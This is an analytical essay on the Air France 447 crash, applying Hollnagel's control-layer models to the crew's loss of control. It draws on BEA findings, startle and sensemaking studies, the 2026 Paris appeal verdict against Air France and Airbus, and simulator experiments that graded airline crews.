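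The crew never called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. All three pilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but in that exercise the only sign was that the speeds disagreed, with no failure messages. Over the Atlantic, the messages came in quick succession, and none indicated that the speeds were unreliable. The flight control computers have a check specifically for blocked probes, which had triggered, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. Woods and Dekker would call this automation silent, although it was not strong, because it had handed control back to the pilots.

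The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and spent about 12 seconds correcting the flight path, asking the pilot flying several times to descend. The nose came down from about 11 degrees to 6, and the pilot monitoring went back to diagnosing the failure, but the aircraft was still climbing. He had asked for a descent without giving a target value, so neither pilot had a number to judge the correction by and see that it was too small.

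BEA suggests that the pilot flying, surprised and under stress, may have made the nose-up inputs because he had begun, more or less consciously, to carry out the climb he had wanted for half an hour. If so, an old plan from a higher control layer directly shaped his stick inputs without anyone checking whether it still made sense. Other possible explanations include his attention to the roll, mental overload from the failure, and the attraction of clear sky at the edge of the cloud.

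Other crews had lost the same control loops and continued their flights. BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and there was no sign that any crew used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Apart from some deliberate descents, the aircraft still stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, because the pilots kept the cruise attitude or descended. The existing attitude gave their regulating loop a target, and not deliberately changing the nose attitude was enough to maintain control.

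An A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to the same outcome in November 2003. Both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them to the stop, and the nose reached 13 degrees. But they pushed down hard each time the stall warning sounded, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four minutes. The initial pull was therefore survivable, and perhaps not very unusual. The thirteen cases were those with enough data to study, so they cannot show how often crews nearly lose control.

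### Feedback that pointed the wrong way

As at Amsterdam, some of the feedback was false. The computers use the measured Mach number to correct the altitude reading, so when the probes iced up, the altitude on the right display fell by about 330 feet and the vertical speed showed a descent of about 600 feet per minute, although the aircraft had not descended. A pilot who trusted the display and wanted to regain the altitude would have pulled up, and BEA thinks this may have contributed to the climb. It can only explain a small part of it, because the reading was wrong by 330 feet and the aircraft climbed 3,000.

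The false speeds also cut short the first stall warning. The warning sounds at a smaller angle of attack when the Mach number is high. When all three measured Mach numbers dropped sharply, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle of attack, and the warning stopped after a fraction of a second, though it should have lasted about five seconds. The pilot monitoring asked what it was, and neither pilot discussed it further.

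Shortly before the long stall warning, he switched the display of his colleague, the pilot flying, to the third air data computer, presumably to give him a valid speed. The second computer, which had been feeding that display, was about to recover, while the third was still wrong, so his colleague went longer without a valid speed.

The flight director bars were a subtler problem. After the autopilot and autothrust disconnect, a pilot has to press a button to re-engage them. The flight director bars, unless someone has switched them off, reappear on their own in vertical speed mode about a second after two sets of air data agree. On this flight the bars came and went several times. When they returned at 02:10:26, their target was a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, a rate the aircraft had reached a few seconds earlier. From 02:10:47 the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. The flight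 director was apparently displaying the pilot's own deviation to him as guidance.

At first the flight director's pitch bar indicated a lower nose than the pilot was holding, and his inputs were consistent with it. Later it indicated a higher one. After the long stall warning began, the bar could have led him to hold about 12.5 degrees, close to the attitude that the stall procedure of the time prescribed just after take-off. A pilot who half remembered that figure would have seen it confirmed on the display.

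Several other cues suggested that the aircraft was flying too fast. An arrow beside the speed scale shows the speed predicted in ten seconds' time. When a probe thaws, the measured speed jumps, and the arrow shows the jump as acceleration. This happened around the time the long stall warning started. One failure message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. Buffet, the shaking that sets in near a stall, began about two seconds after the warning, and pilots wrongly associate it with excessive speed. The pilot flying later said he had the impression of speed, and he pulled the thrust levers back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Those actions are sensible in an overspeed but dangerous in a stall.

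The best-known trap came after the aircraft had stalled:

1. The angle of attack passed 40 degrees, and the measured speeds fell to very low values.
2. Below 60 knots the computers treat the readings from the angle-of-attack sensors as invalid, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and could otherwise cause false alarms. The stall warning stopped.
3. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the angle of attack decreased, the readings became valid and the warning came back.
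4. When he pulled the nose up, the readings became invalid and the warning stopped again.

Lowering the nose, the correct response to the stall, triggered the stall warning, while raising it silenced the warning. On at least two occasions, the pilot flying pulled back on the sidestick when the warning returned. In a control loop that uses the warning as its error signal, the feedback had therefore reversed sign.

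This logic did not cause the stall. The stall warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots had not reacted as expected. By 02:12 only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The main harm of the cut-out was that it made the situation harder for the captain to understand. He entered the cockpit about three seconds before the continuous warning ended, and the warning then started and stopped ten times, mixed with another alarm.

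The pilots also lacked useful feedback. The A330 has no display of the angle of attack. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot approaching a stall feels that he has to pull harder and harder. In alternate law he does not, because the computers hold the commanded load factor for him. As the pilot flying kept pulling, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there. The pilot at Nagoya could at least feel the stabiliser working against him, but on Air France 447 it moved in the direction the pilot was commanding, and he could not feel it through the stick. His colleague could not easily see his inputs either, since each pilot has a small stick on the outer side of his seat.

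### Whether the crew were confused about modes

The disconnection was an automation surprise, but the crew understood at once that they had to fly by hand. The pilot flying knew that the autopilot was off, and the pilot monitoring read out the loss of autothrust.

The control law is also a mode, because an A330 with the stick fully back will stall in alternate law but not in normal law. The change between them was indirect. The pilot monitoring read out the words "alternate law" 11 seconds after the disconnection, but it is less certain that the crew understood what they meant. The failure message was imprecise, because it announced that protections were lost although some remained. BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have taken in the change and may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

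This would be mode confusion only in the looser sense, a misunderstanding of a known mode. It would explain why the pilot held the nose up and applied full thrust while the stall warning kept sounding. But a pilot who fully understood alternate law and applied the low-altitude stall procedure at 38,000 feet would have done much the same, as would one who did not register the warning. The recordings do not show which explanation is correct, because neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall.

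There is better evidence of confusion about the flight director. Before the disconnection, following its bars would have kept the aircraft at 35,000 feet, but afterwards following the same green bars meant climbing. Only the annunciator showed the mode change, and nobody called it out. After the stall warning began, the nose stayed close to the bar, on average slightly above it. BEA considers it likely that the pilot flying was trying to follow the bar without having noticed the mode change. That is mode confusion in the strict sense, caused by an indirect mode change.

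The flight director cannot have prompted the climb, because its bars were absent from 02:10:08 to 02:10:17, when the pilot flying was raising the nose towards 11 degrees. Mode confusion may help explain why he did not recover, but the initial loss of control over the flight path can be explained without it. Classing Air France 447 as a mode confusion accident therefore puts the emphasis in the wrong place.

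### What other explanations do better

In the layered reading, the regulating loop lost its target and nobody set a new one. This locates the failure fairly precisely but does not explain why two trained pilots left the loop without a target, or why they ignored a voice repeating the word "stall".

The BEA's human factors group considered whether another crew would have responded as this one did. It concluded that other crews would largely have done the same in neglecting the procedure and disregarding the first stall warning. In seventeen similar events, crews rarely used the procedure, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. The two co-pilots' training offered little help, because they had encountered stalls only in basic training and in early simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and with the warning expected. One extra degree of angle of attack corresponds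 to a loss of about 5 knots near the ground but about 25 knots in cruise, so the margin a pilot learns at low altitude is misleading in cruise.

Hearing is unreliable under load. The BEA cites experiments in which people busy with a visual task tend to favour what they see when it conflicts with what they hear. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. The ECOM loops represent information as either passing upwards or not, so they cannot represent a warning that reaches the ear but is not noticed.

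BEA also found that the captain had implicitly left the less experienced co-pilot as his deputy, without addressing that pilot's worries about the storms. After the autopilot disconnected, leadership passed to the pilot monitoring without anyone saying so. A control-loop model that treats the crew as a single controller leaves out these relations between the pilots. BEA considers the first nose-up input fairly easy to understand, but it cannot fully account for why the inputs continued.

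The organisational study *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) starts from a paradox noted by safety researchers, that systems which are very safe in normal conditions may be vulnerable in unusual ones. It borrows the concept of organisational limits from studies of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. An organisation has limits on what it can do reliably, and failures happen when events or ambitions push it past them. Automation affects these limits by keeping pilots away from dangerous situations, which also deprives them of experience in handling such situations. When the protection suddenly disappears, the crew are in a region of flight that the automation had kept them out of, with little time to learn about it.

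This explains why the skill was missing, whereas the layered reading only assumes that it was. ECOM describes who is running a loop at a given moment, but not how ten years of letting the autopilot run it affect the person who may have to take over. Oliver and colleagues also place the accident in a pattern, citing figures from the airline association IATA that 37 fatal loss-of-control accidents between 2010 and 2014 caused 43% of all deaths in commercial aviation in that period.

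Their explanation accounts less well for what happened on that particular night. The crews in the thirteen earlier events flew similar aircraft, presumably with as little practice at hand flying in cruise, and they kept control. Erosion of skill makes a bad outcome more likely but doesn't determine which crew will have one. The concept of a limit is also very broad. It covers perceptions, policies, technology and the laws of physics, and it is hard to think of an accident that would not involve passing one. The layered reading is more useful for identifying what the crew needed in the first ten seconds, which was one number for pitch and one for thrust.

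### The courts and the chain of causes

The French courts have considered who should have foreseen that a crew might not supply those numbers. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter but acknowledged their civil liability, as Bir (2026) reports in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*. The court reasoned that the companies had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they later appealed, and in November 2025 they asked for convictions.

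On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" and fining each the maximum of €225,000. According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Air France was accused of not training its crews for iced probes despite knowing the risk, and Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines urgently about faults with the probes and to ensure that crews were trained. An earlier AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

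The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots' actions took place. She argued that the pull on the stick was itself a consequence, and that the companies could have prevented it if they had grasped how serious the probe failures were. The phrase "solely and entirely" in the verdict therefore does not mean that the court thought the pilots' inputs irrelevant, a view the flight data could not support.

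Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* describes a wide gap between this chain and an investigation report that focused mainly on the pilots. The gap is real but narrower than the headlines suggest. The six events in BEA's summary are mostly things the crew did or failed to do, but its analysis describes how Airbus, Air France and the authorities exchanged a great deal of information about iced probes and worked on better ones. They considered the remaining risk under control because a procedure existed and the earlier flights had stayed close to their paths. Nobody examined the fact that crews were not using the procedure. Boeing had reasoned similarly about the 737's radio altimeter, and there too a record of crews coping had hidden the safeguard's weakness.

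The BEA states that its investigations do not aim to apportion blame. Its investigators ask what to change, and the answer may well be a display or a simulator exercise, whereas the court had to decide whether particular companies were at fault and whether that fault led to the deaths. The court's finding is closer to the idea of a joint cognitive system in that it does not treat the pilots' errors as starting points. It is further from that idea in that a criminal verdict has to separate the parts of the system in order to convict some of them. The French pilots' union welcomed the decision and said that placing responsibility solely on the pilots would be unacceptable.

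Analysts told Reuters they did not expect the ruling to change regulators' views of the crash. The rules on airspeed sensors and pilot training had already changed after the accident. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Alain Jakubowicz, a lawyer for the families, did not rule out a third full trial if that court faults the verdict.

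## Collapse into scrambled control

According to Flying magazine, the BEA found that the Air France 447 co-pilots' actions became less and less structured until they suffered "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The nearest equivalent on Hollnagel's COCOM scale is scrambled control, the lowest grade. Both phrases describe the crew's final state, but it is harder to explain how control degraded so fast when the same pilots had been calmly discussing the weather two minutes earlier.

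### A loop that feeds itself

A crew who cannot explain an event need time to interpret it. If a response seems necessary before they have done so, they act on a guess. Their action changes the flight, and some of the changes look like further symptoms of the original fault, so the crew have more to interpret and less time to do it.

Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, describe how perceived time drives this collapse. When someone already in scrambled control takes a wrong action, the goal moves further away, less time seems to be left, and they panic. A correct action brings the goal nearer, so more time seems to be available and the grade of control rises.

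A rough calculation shows how hasty responses can seem harmless at first and then overwhelm the crew. If interpreting an event takes 20 seconds, and each hasty response produces on average *k* new events that also need interpreting, then every original event takes the crew 20 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) seconds in total. This equals 20/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1, which gives 25 seconds when *k* is 0.2, 40 seconds when it is 0.5 and 200 seconds when it is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or above, the total grows without limit. Real events overlap and differ in difficulty, but the threshold resembles a pattern David Woods describes in an interview with Shorrock, *On being prepared to be surprised*. People compensate for a growing problem until they have no capacity left, which control engineers call saturation, and then performance collapses suddenly.

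All four of COCOM's criteria change as the loop runs. The time the crew think they have probably shrinks first. They then evaluate less thoroughly, checking whether the last action did anything instead of asking what the result means for the plan. They choose actions from habit or in response to the loudest alarm rather than from the plan. They also lose goals, most easily the longer-term ones, so a crew can be working hard on a failure message without keeping track of where the aircraft should be going. Poorer evaluation and poorer choices then make the next action more likely to be wrong.

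*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) assumes that a pilot stuck on a conflict with the automation focuses mostly on that conflict, leaving less attention for alarms and the basic flight parameters.

Acting before interpreting is sometimes right, though. Woods points out to Shorrock that a pilot who is losing engine power has to stabilise the flight before he knows the reason, and that the aircraft's response then helps him find it. Setting the memorised pitch and thrust for unreliable airspeed is a similar action. It keeps the aircraft safe whatever the cause and produces few new events for the pilot to explain.

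There is some evidence that crews can recover from scrambled control. Stanton and colleagues had 24 teams of four people run a simulated gas network for about an hour each, and graded every minute of video on COCOM's scale. The teams changed grade 280 times, all but five of them to a neighbouring grade. They entered scrambled control 47 times and left it 45 times, always for opportunistic control. Strategic control was harder to regain, as teams left it 19 times and returned only five times. However, people running a gas network have minutes to recover, and most of the participants were students with nothing at stake.

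### Startle and surprise

Investigators and trainers often explain the first link in this chain as "startle", a word that Woods thinks aviation misuses. Startle is a bodily reaction to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a bang or a flash. The reflex, which includes blinking and raised shoulders, typically comes within a tenth of a second. If the threat persists, a stress response follows, in which the heart beats faster and the body releases the hormone cortisol. Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected, so a display that quietly goes blank can be very surprising without being startling.

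Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle from those of surprise. Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Six of the flights included an event such as a lightning strike, a false stall warning or an engine failure. While flying, the pilots listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for an odd number and twice for an even one. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

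Each extra point on the startle scale was associated with responses 49 milliseconds slower, while surprise had no significant effect of its own. The type of event mattered more than either. With both controlled for, pilots responded 257 milliseconds more slowly after an engine failure than on a normal take-off, whereas going from the bottom to the top of the startle scale corresponds to a delay of about 200 milliseconds. The lightning strike and the blank display disturbed pilots only briefly, but when they had to counter a control problem by hand, the disturbance lasted throughout the 28 seconds measured.

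These pilots flew alone and knew they were in no danger, so real startle is probably stronger. Woods thinks a response that takes five to ten seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in the air. Even so, startle is a plausible explanation for the bad first ten seconds on Air France 447 but a poor explanation for the next four minutes. Stress can last longer than the startle reflex. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* summarises a model in which stress impairs the slow, deliberate thinking a surprised pilot needs to find a new explanation, and makes an explanation from recent experience that only partly fits more attractive. If no explanation fits, the pilot may suffer a complete "loss of grip".

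The null result for surprise offers limited reassurance. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking, whereas a crew with three blocked speed probes and a screen full of messages had to rethink a great deal.

### Finding a new frame

*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) calls this rethinking "re-framing". A frame is the understanding a pilot uses to connect observations and anticipate what comes next. In COCOM's cycle, it is the understanding that leads to action. A surprise is an observation that doesn't fit the current frame. The pilot can then explain the observation away, extend the frame to include it, compare several frames, or switch to a new one.

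Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 airline pilots, 14 of them instructors and examiners, and collected 48 cases of surprise. The cases show how re-framing fails, but they are memories of events that went reasonably well, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such events happen.

Some crews settle on an explanation too early. In one case, a first officer alone in the cockpit saw a fuel imbalance warning and found a difference of 600 kg between the tanks. He decided it was a leak and took out the leak checklist. When the captain came back, the first officer told him it was a leak, and the captain agreed. They followed the checklist and shut down a healthy engine. One tank still held as much fuel as it had before take-off, which did not fit a leak, but neither pilot noticed. The real fault was a damaged valve between the tanks.

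Sometimes pilots can't find a frame that explains what they are seeing. One crew received a warning during descent that their airspeed sensors disagreed, yet all the airspeed displays matched. They put it down to a fault in the warning system. Then a second failure message appeared, the autothrust added power for no apparent reason, and the aircraft began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain stopped trying to explain the fault, switched off the automation and returned to a frame he knew well, flying by hand. Rankin and colleagues added abandoning the search in this way to the model they had started from. They also added rapid switching, for cases such as an accidental go-around, where the right frame is clear but the pilots have only seconds to adopt it.

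Noticing a surprise is much easier than resolving one. Pizziol and colleagues put ten general aviation pilots in a simulator with an autopilot that had three known traps. All ten noticed the conflict caused by the last trap, but only one said he had understood what the autopilot was doing.

Pilots disagreed about when to give up on the automation and take over. Several recommended flying manually whenever the automation is confusing, while others preferred to "sit on your hands" and let it handle the situation. Rankin and colleagues warn that taking control too quickly can make matters worse, and cite Air France 447 as an example. That example fits badly because the autopilot had already disconnected, so the pilots had to take over. Unlike them, the captain with the conflicting airspeed warning also had speed displays that kept working. Manual flying is a usable frame only for a pilot who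 knows what attitude and thrust to aim for.

### Air France 447 in four windows

The grades in this table are an interpretation of the recorded facts, because the BEA did not grade the crew on COCOM's scale. A new window starts when the autopilot disconnects, when the long stall warning begins and when the captain returns.

| Window (UTC) | Goals | Time, as the crew saw it | Evaluation | Choice of action | Grade |
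|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:08:00 to 02:10:05 | Several: avoid the weather, climb if possible, continue to Paris | Adequate | Detailed: weather radar, outside temperature, height | From plans and experience | Tactical |
| 02:10:05 to 02:10:51 | Competing: level the wings, diagnose the failure, recall the captain | Just adequate, and shrinking | Concrete: failure messages read out, requests to descend without a figure | Mostly from habit | Opportunistic |
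| 02:10:51 to 02:11:42 | None stated for the flight path | Probably inadequate | Rudimentary: neither pilot mentions the stall | From association, or random | Between opportunistic and scrambled |
| 02:11:42 to 02:14:28 | One at most, to regain control | Probably inadequate | Rudimentary: the pilots doubt their displays | Little visible connection to a plan | Scrambled |

The loop starts in the second window. The original fault was nearly over before the long stall warning began, and by then the climb had caused a falling speed, an altitude alert and the warning itself. From 02:10:51 onwards, most of what the crew had to interpret resulted from their own inputs, but they could not have known that without first understanding the climb. By this point, *k* in the calculation above had passed 1.

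Returning to the cockpit did not put the captain outside the loop, because he had to interpret a minute and a half of events he had not seen, and the best single clue, the continuous stall warning, stopped almost as soon as he arrived.

The grade for the first window has the strongest evidence, because the pilots talked through their options. In the second, the voice recording shows fairly well what the pilot monitoring was attending to, but neither recorder shows what pitch attitude the pilot flying wanted. A single grade for the crew also hides the fact that one pilot was briefly evaluating the flight path while the other was absorbed in the roll.

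The time column for the last two windows is almost entirely inference, because time in COCOM means how much time the crew felt they had, and none of them survived to report it. The evidence that they did little evaluation is much better, since the recordings contain no discussion of the long stall warning.

"Random" is the most doubtful entry. The pilot flying may have been applying the low-altitude stall procedure, following the flight director bar, reacting to an imagined overspeed, or acting on a learned link between raising the nose and silencing the warning. Any of these would make his actions associative, which is the opportunistic grade. His actions look random only when compared with the true state of the aircraft. The fourth window is therefore graded scrambled mainly because evaluation and goals were missing.

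### Crews that made time

Many failures at once do not have to lead to scrambled control. Woltjer and colleagues cite the successful handling of Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, when an engine explosion on an Airbus A380 caused a series of further faults.

Two of the cases that Rankin and colleagues collected show how a crew can keep enough time to make decisions. In one, a nose wheel did not retract properly after take-off on a long flight. The crew had to return, and dumping fuel so they could land safely took about an hour. During that time, they debated the safest way to land with a maintenance technician who was on board as a passenger. The captain was not assertive and there were too many opinions, but nobody had to act on a guess.

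In the other, on a night departure, the autopilot disengaged a few seconds after every attempt to engage it. The pilot flying levelled off at about 5,000 feet and flew by hand. He checked the circuit breakers, called the technicians on the ground, found nothing and turned back. He later learned that the likely cause was a sensor that made the systems behave as if the aircraft were still on the ground.

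The second crew stayed in control without finding the right frame. They levelled off to stabilise the lower loops, then switched to a goal for the flight that did not depend on the diagnosis. An unexplained autopilot fault matters much less to a crew who will land in half an hour. In the simulator flights that Woltjer and colleagues graded, crews also reached the higher grades largely by creating time. In *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) found that managing the next few minutes before starting to solve the problem was associated with better performance, but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

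The crew of Air France 447 could have gained time without entering a holding pattern or diverting, by keeping the cruise attitude and setting cruise thrust until the probes cleared. Most earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise did something similar, whether or not they meant to gain time.

### Is "scrambled" more than a name for failure?

One objection is that this reasoning is circular. An analyst calls the crew's control scrambled because the aircraft crashed, then uses scrambled control to explain the crash. BEA's phrase is open to the same objection, since its investigators also knew how the flight had ended.

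Defenders of COCOM can answer that raters do not need to know the outcome. While an event is still going on, raters can see how much time a crew seem to have, how carefully they check results and what they base their actions on. Stanton and colleagues graded their teams in this way, minute by minute. Woltjer and colleagues graded crews separately from the industry experts who scored the crews' actions. *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, by Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson, derives a protocol from COCOM that deliberately shifts attention from good and bad behavior to what a team is doing.

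The grade also doesn't always match the outcome, so the two are not the same thing. A rater would probably have called the crew who shut down the healthy engine tactical, because they were orderly, had time and worked from a checklist. The TAM crew in 2003 would have earned a low grade for their first seconds, when they also pulled up, but they recovered and flew on.

The reply is weaker when it comes to how the grading works in practice:

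- Stanton and colleagues checked their grading with a second rater on only three of the 24 tapes. The rank correlation was 0.79, which shows that the raters ordered the minutes similarly. One of them could still have graded consistently lower than the other.
- They did not compare the grades with how well the teams ran the gas network. They assumed that tactical control is better than scrambled control.
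- Woltjer and colleagues graded whole phases of a flight, so their raters had presumably seen how each phase ended.
- Raters have to infer perceived time from behavior. If they take hurried actions as the sign of a shortage, the time criterion and the action criterion are no longer independent.
- To call an action random, a rater needs some idea of what a sensible action would have been, and knowing the outcome makes that much easier to see.

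The criteria make "scrambled" usable as a description, at least where raters have good recordings and a surviving crew to question, but the word adds little as an explanation. The loop explains more because it makes a falsifiable claim that a crew who gain time will recover their grade and a crew who lose it will slip further. A fair test would stop each recording at the same early moment, have raters grade the crew up to that point, and then compare the grades with what happened next. The transitions in the gas network study fit the claim but do not test it, since nobody varied the time available independently of what the teams did.

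A second model of lost control does not use grades. Researchers in air traffic control extended ECOM with a list of strategies that a joint system has to keep up to stay in control. The system has to keep control of its actions, transfer control between its parts, coordinate, and choose a new way of working or a route to recovery when control breaks down. The researchers treat a loss of control as a failure to adapt one of these strategies.

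All four failed on Air France 447. The aircraft climbed though nobody had decided to climb. Control passed from the autopilot to a pilot who had no target. At 02:11:37 the pilot monitoring took control, and the pilot flying took it back moments later without saying so. The requests to descend included no figure. The crew never switched from flying by their speed displays to flying by pitch and thrust. This list is more useful than a grade to someone debriefing a crew, because each item suggests something to practise. But it is just as prone to hindsight bias, since an analyst who knows that control was lost will look for a failed strategy and usually find one. It also has no equivalent of COCOM's column for time, so it cannot predict how quickly a crew will run out of time.

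## Simulator experiments that scored crews by control layer

In a simulator, researchers can put many crews through the same problem and compare them, whereas accident analysts have one crew to study and already know how the flight ended. Woltjer and colleagues ran two such experiments for Man4Gen, a European research project on how pilots regain control of highly automated airliners, and sorted what the crews did into ECOM's four loops. As far as they know, nobody had applied the model to a cockpit on this scale before.

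The crews were airline pilots, a captain and a first officer from the same airline wherever possible. They flew a research simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, set up as a Boeing 747-400 for 12 crews and as an Airbus A330 for 10. The paper came out in 2026, but the project had reported on both experiments by the end of 2015.

### Two flights with scripted trouble

The scenario writers first chose the effect they wanted on a crew, such as surprise or an ambiguous choice, then picked failures and weather to produce it. Niedermeier, Buch and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the Unexpected*, call this "challenge-centric" design.

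The 747 crews were near the end of a long-haul flight when three things went wrong:

1. On the final approach, the wind shifted and strengthened, which upset the approach. A crew that pressed on lost sight of the runway at the height where they had to decide whether to land, so every crew had to go around.
2. During the go-around, the autopilot stopped following the heading that the crew had selected.
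3. In the climb, birds hit the engines. Engine 1 failed, and engines 3 and 4 surged and stalled until the pilots reduced their thrust.

After that, the crews could return to land at once or first stabilise the aircraft and work out what was wrong.

The A330 crews took off from Amsterdam with thunderstorms moving towards the airport. About nine minutes later, the aircraft's systems alerted them to high oil temperature in engine 2. If they did nothing for two minutes, a warning told them to shut the engine down. When lightning then struck, the thrust lever of engine 1 failed and the autothrust became unreliable.

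The designers had invented the autothrust fault, so no manual described it. The autothrust worked in a climb or descent at constant thrust, but it disconnected or failed to engage when a crew chose a mode in which it has to hold the speed. Mohrmann and Field, who seem to have used the same scenario, explain that the lever fault left engine 1 with only two settings. It ran close to full power, or at idle once the crew extended the landing gear or the slats on the front of the wing. A working autothrust could have set any thrust in between.

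The crew also had to choose where to land. Amsterdam was more convenient for the airline, but strong crosswinds were forecast there and the storms would probably close the airport soon. Brussels and the other alternatives had better weather.

### Coding by layer and scoring by experts

The researchers transcribed the recordings and assigned the crews' remarks and actions to a loop. Asking for the weather at an airport, for example, counted as monitoring. Three raters developed the scheme independently on two of the 747 crews, then extended it to the others until they agreed fully. Their full agreement after discussion is little guide to how often they disagreed beforehand, which another team would need to know before trying to reproduce the coding.

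Each coded item was a separate remark or action, so the coding captured little of the continuous work. In the published A330 counts, each crew has between 4 and 25 tracking activities for an entire flight, although the pilots or the automation were moving the control surfaces throughout. The coding therefore describes the pilots' part of the joint cognitive system much better than the automation's.

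Three industry experts scored each crew against a list of desired actions and decisions, giving one point for each item the crew carried out. Two of these raters also gave the COCOM grades for the 747 flights. Field, Woltjer and colleagues (2015) had already described this combination of control models and expert judgement in *Experimental Investigation of Flight Crew Strategies in Handling Unexpected Events*.

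The 747 list had two items for the heading fault, seven for managing the engines and eight for the second approach. One item is therefore worth 14 percentage points on the engines and 12.5 on the approach, so small differences between crews mean little.

### What separated the 747 crews

Woltjer and colleagues analysed nine of the 12 crews in detail, five with scores towards the low end and four towards the high end. They gave each crew a short label describing its movement through the loops. The labels below are slightly abridged, and the item counts are calculated from the published percentages.

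| Crew | Managing the engines | Grade | Items | Second approach | Grade | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation, action, evaluation, action | Tactical | 4 of 7 (57%) | Asked for help, assessed, followed through | Tactical | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| 2 | Identified, discussed, acted | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 2 (29%) | Set a goal, but followed unclear plans | Opportunistic, partly tactical | 5 (63%) |
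| 4 | Evaluated, put actions in order | Opportunistic, falling to scrambled | 3 (43%) | No discussion, aimed to land | Opportunistic, partly scrambled | 0 (0%) |
| 5 | Discussion and inaction | Scrambled to opportunistic | 2 (29%) | Considered alternatives, put flying first | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 3 (38%) |
| 6 | Evaluation, action, evaluation, action, recap | Tactical to strategic | 5 (71%) | Double-checked, followed through across loops | Tactical to strategic | 6 (75%) |
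| 8 | Quick actions, little discussion | Opportunistic | 4 (57%) | Discussed options, acted to save time | Tactical, partly opportunistic | 4 (50%) |
| 10 | Identified, acted, evaluated | Strategic, partly tactical | 4 (57%) | Took time, assessed risks | Strategic to tactical | 6 (75%) |
| 11 | Discussion and action out of step | Opportunistic | 2 (29%) | Bought time, looked further ahead | Tactical to strategic | 6 (75%) |
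| 12 | Immediate action, less evaluation | Falling to scrambled | 1 (14%) | Acted without evaluating first | Scrambled, partly opportunistic | 1 (13%) |

Crew 6 made time for itself, checked the state of the engines, acted, checked the result, and then reviewed its decisions. Crew 12 had just enough time for the engines while flying parallel to the runway, but then turned towards it early. The early turn left the crew short of time, and its evaluation, already rudimentary, almost stopped. Crew 4 made a similar short turn and, like Crew 12, slid towards scrambled control.

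Crews could do badly by acting too slowly as well as too fast. Crew 5 discussed the engines at length without settling their status or deciding what to do, until too little time remained for either. Crew 11 was equally weak on the engines, but it gave itself more time before the second approach and scored as well as any crew on it. Because the two tasks overlapped, its grade evidently depended on the task as well as the pilots.

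From these patterns, Woltjer and colleagues conclude that crews do better when they move regularly and often between the loops. In a good sequence, a procedure or checklist prompts an activity in the monitoring loop. The pilots talk it over and decide in the regulating loop, then carry it out there or in tracking. They then discuss whether the engine indications match the values they wanted, and whether those values fit the plan. Occasionally they also ask whether the goal still makes sense. In the weaker crews, a decision in the monitoring loop led to no action in the lower loops, or an observation in the lower loops never reached the plan.

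This conclusion rests on plots and labels, since the paper has no count of how often each crew moved between loops. Ranking the nine crews by grade and by the experts' scores gives a correlation of about 0.75 for the engines and 0.90 for the second approach. Woltjer and colleagues did not calculate a correlation, because neither scale has equal steps. The figures also depend on how one orders mixed grades such as "opportunistic, partly tactical", and leaving out the three middling crews makes the agreement look stronger than it would be across all 12.

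The two measures also agree partly because most of the eight items on the experts' list for the second approach involve evaluation, which is what the COCOM graders were looking for. These items include reviewing the state of the aircraft, assessing the runways and discussing the aircraft's energy. The measures agree less well on the engine items, which are mostly actions and checklists. Crew 8, for example, acted quickly with little discussion and got an opportunistic grade, but earned as many engine points as crews 1 and 10, whose grades were much higher.

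The other outliers are harder to explain. Crew 2 had the same grade on both tasks but scored 29% on one and 63% on the other, even though the raters noted a mismatch in how it worked with the automation on the second approach. Crews 4 and 5 scored lower on that approach than their grades suggest. Woltjer and colleagues picked the nine crews by their scores, so it is unclear whether the graders knew the experts' rating of a crew when they graded it.

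### The autopilot that ignored the heading

The heading fault on the 747 is the closest thing to an automation surprise that the study analysed. The crews had set the right target and were not wrong about any mode, but the autopilot failed to follow the target, so the break was in the tracking loop.

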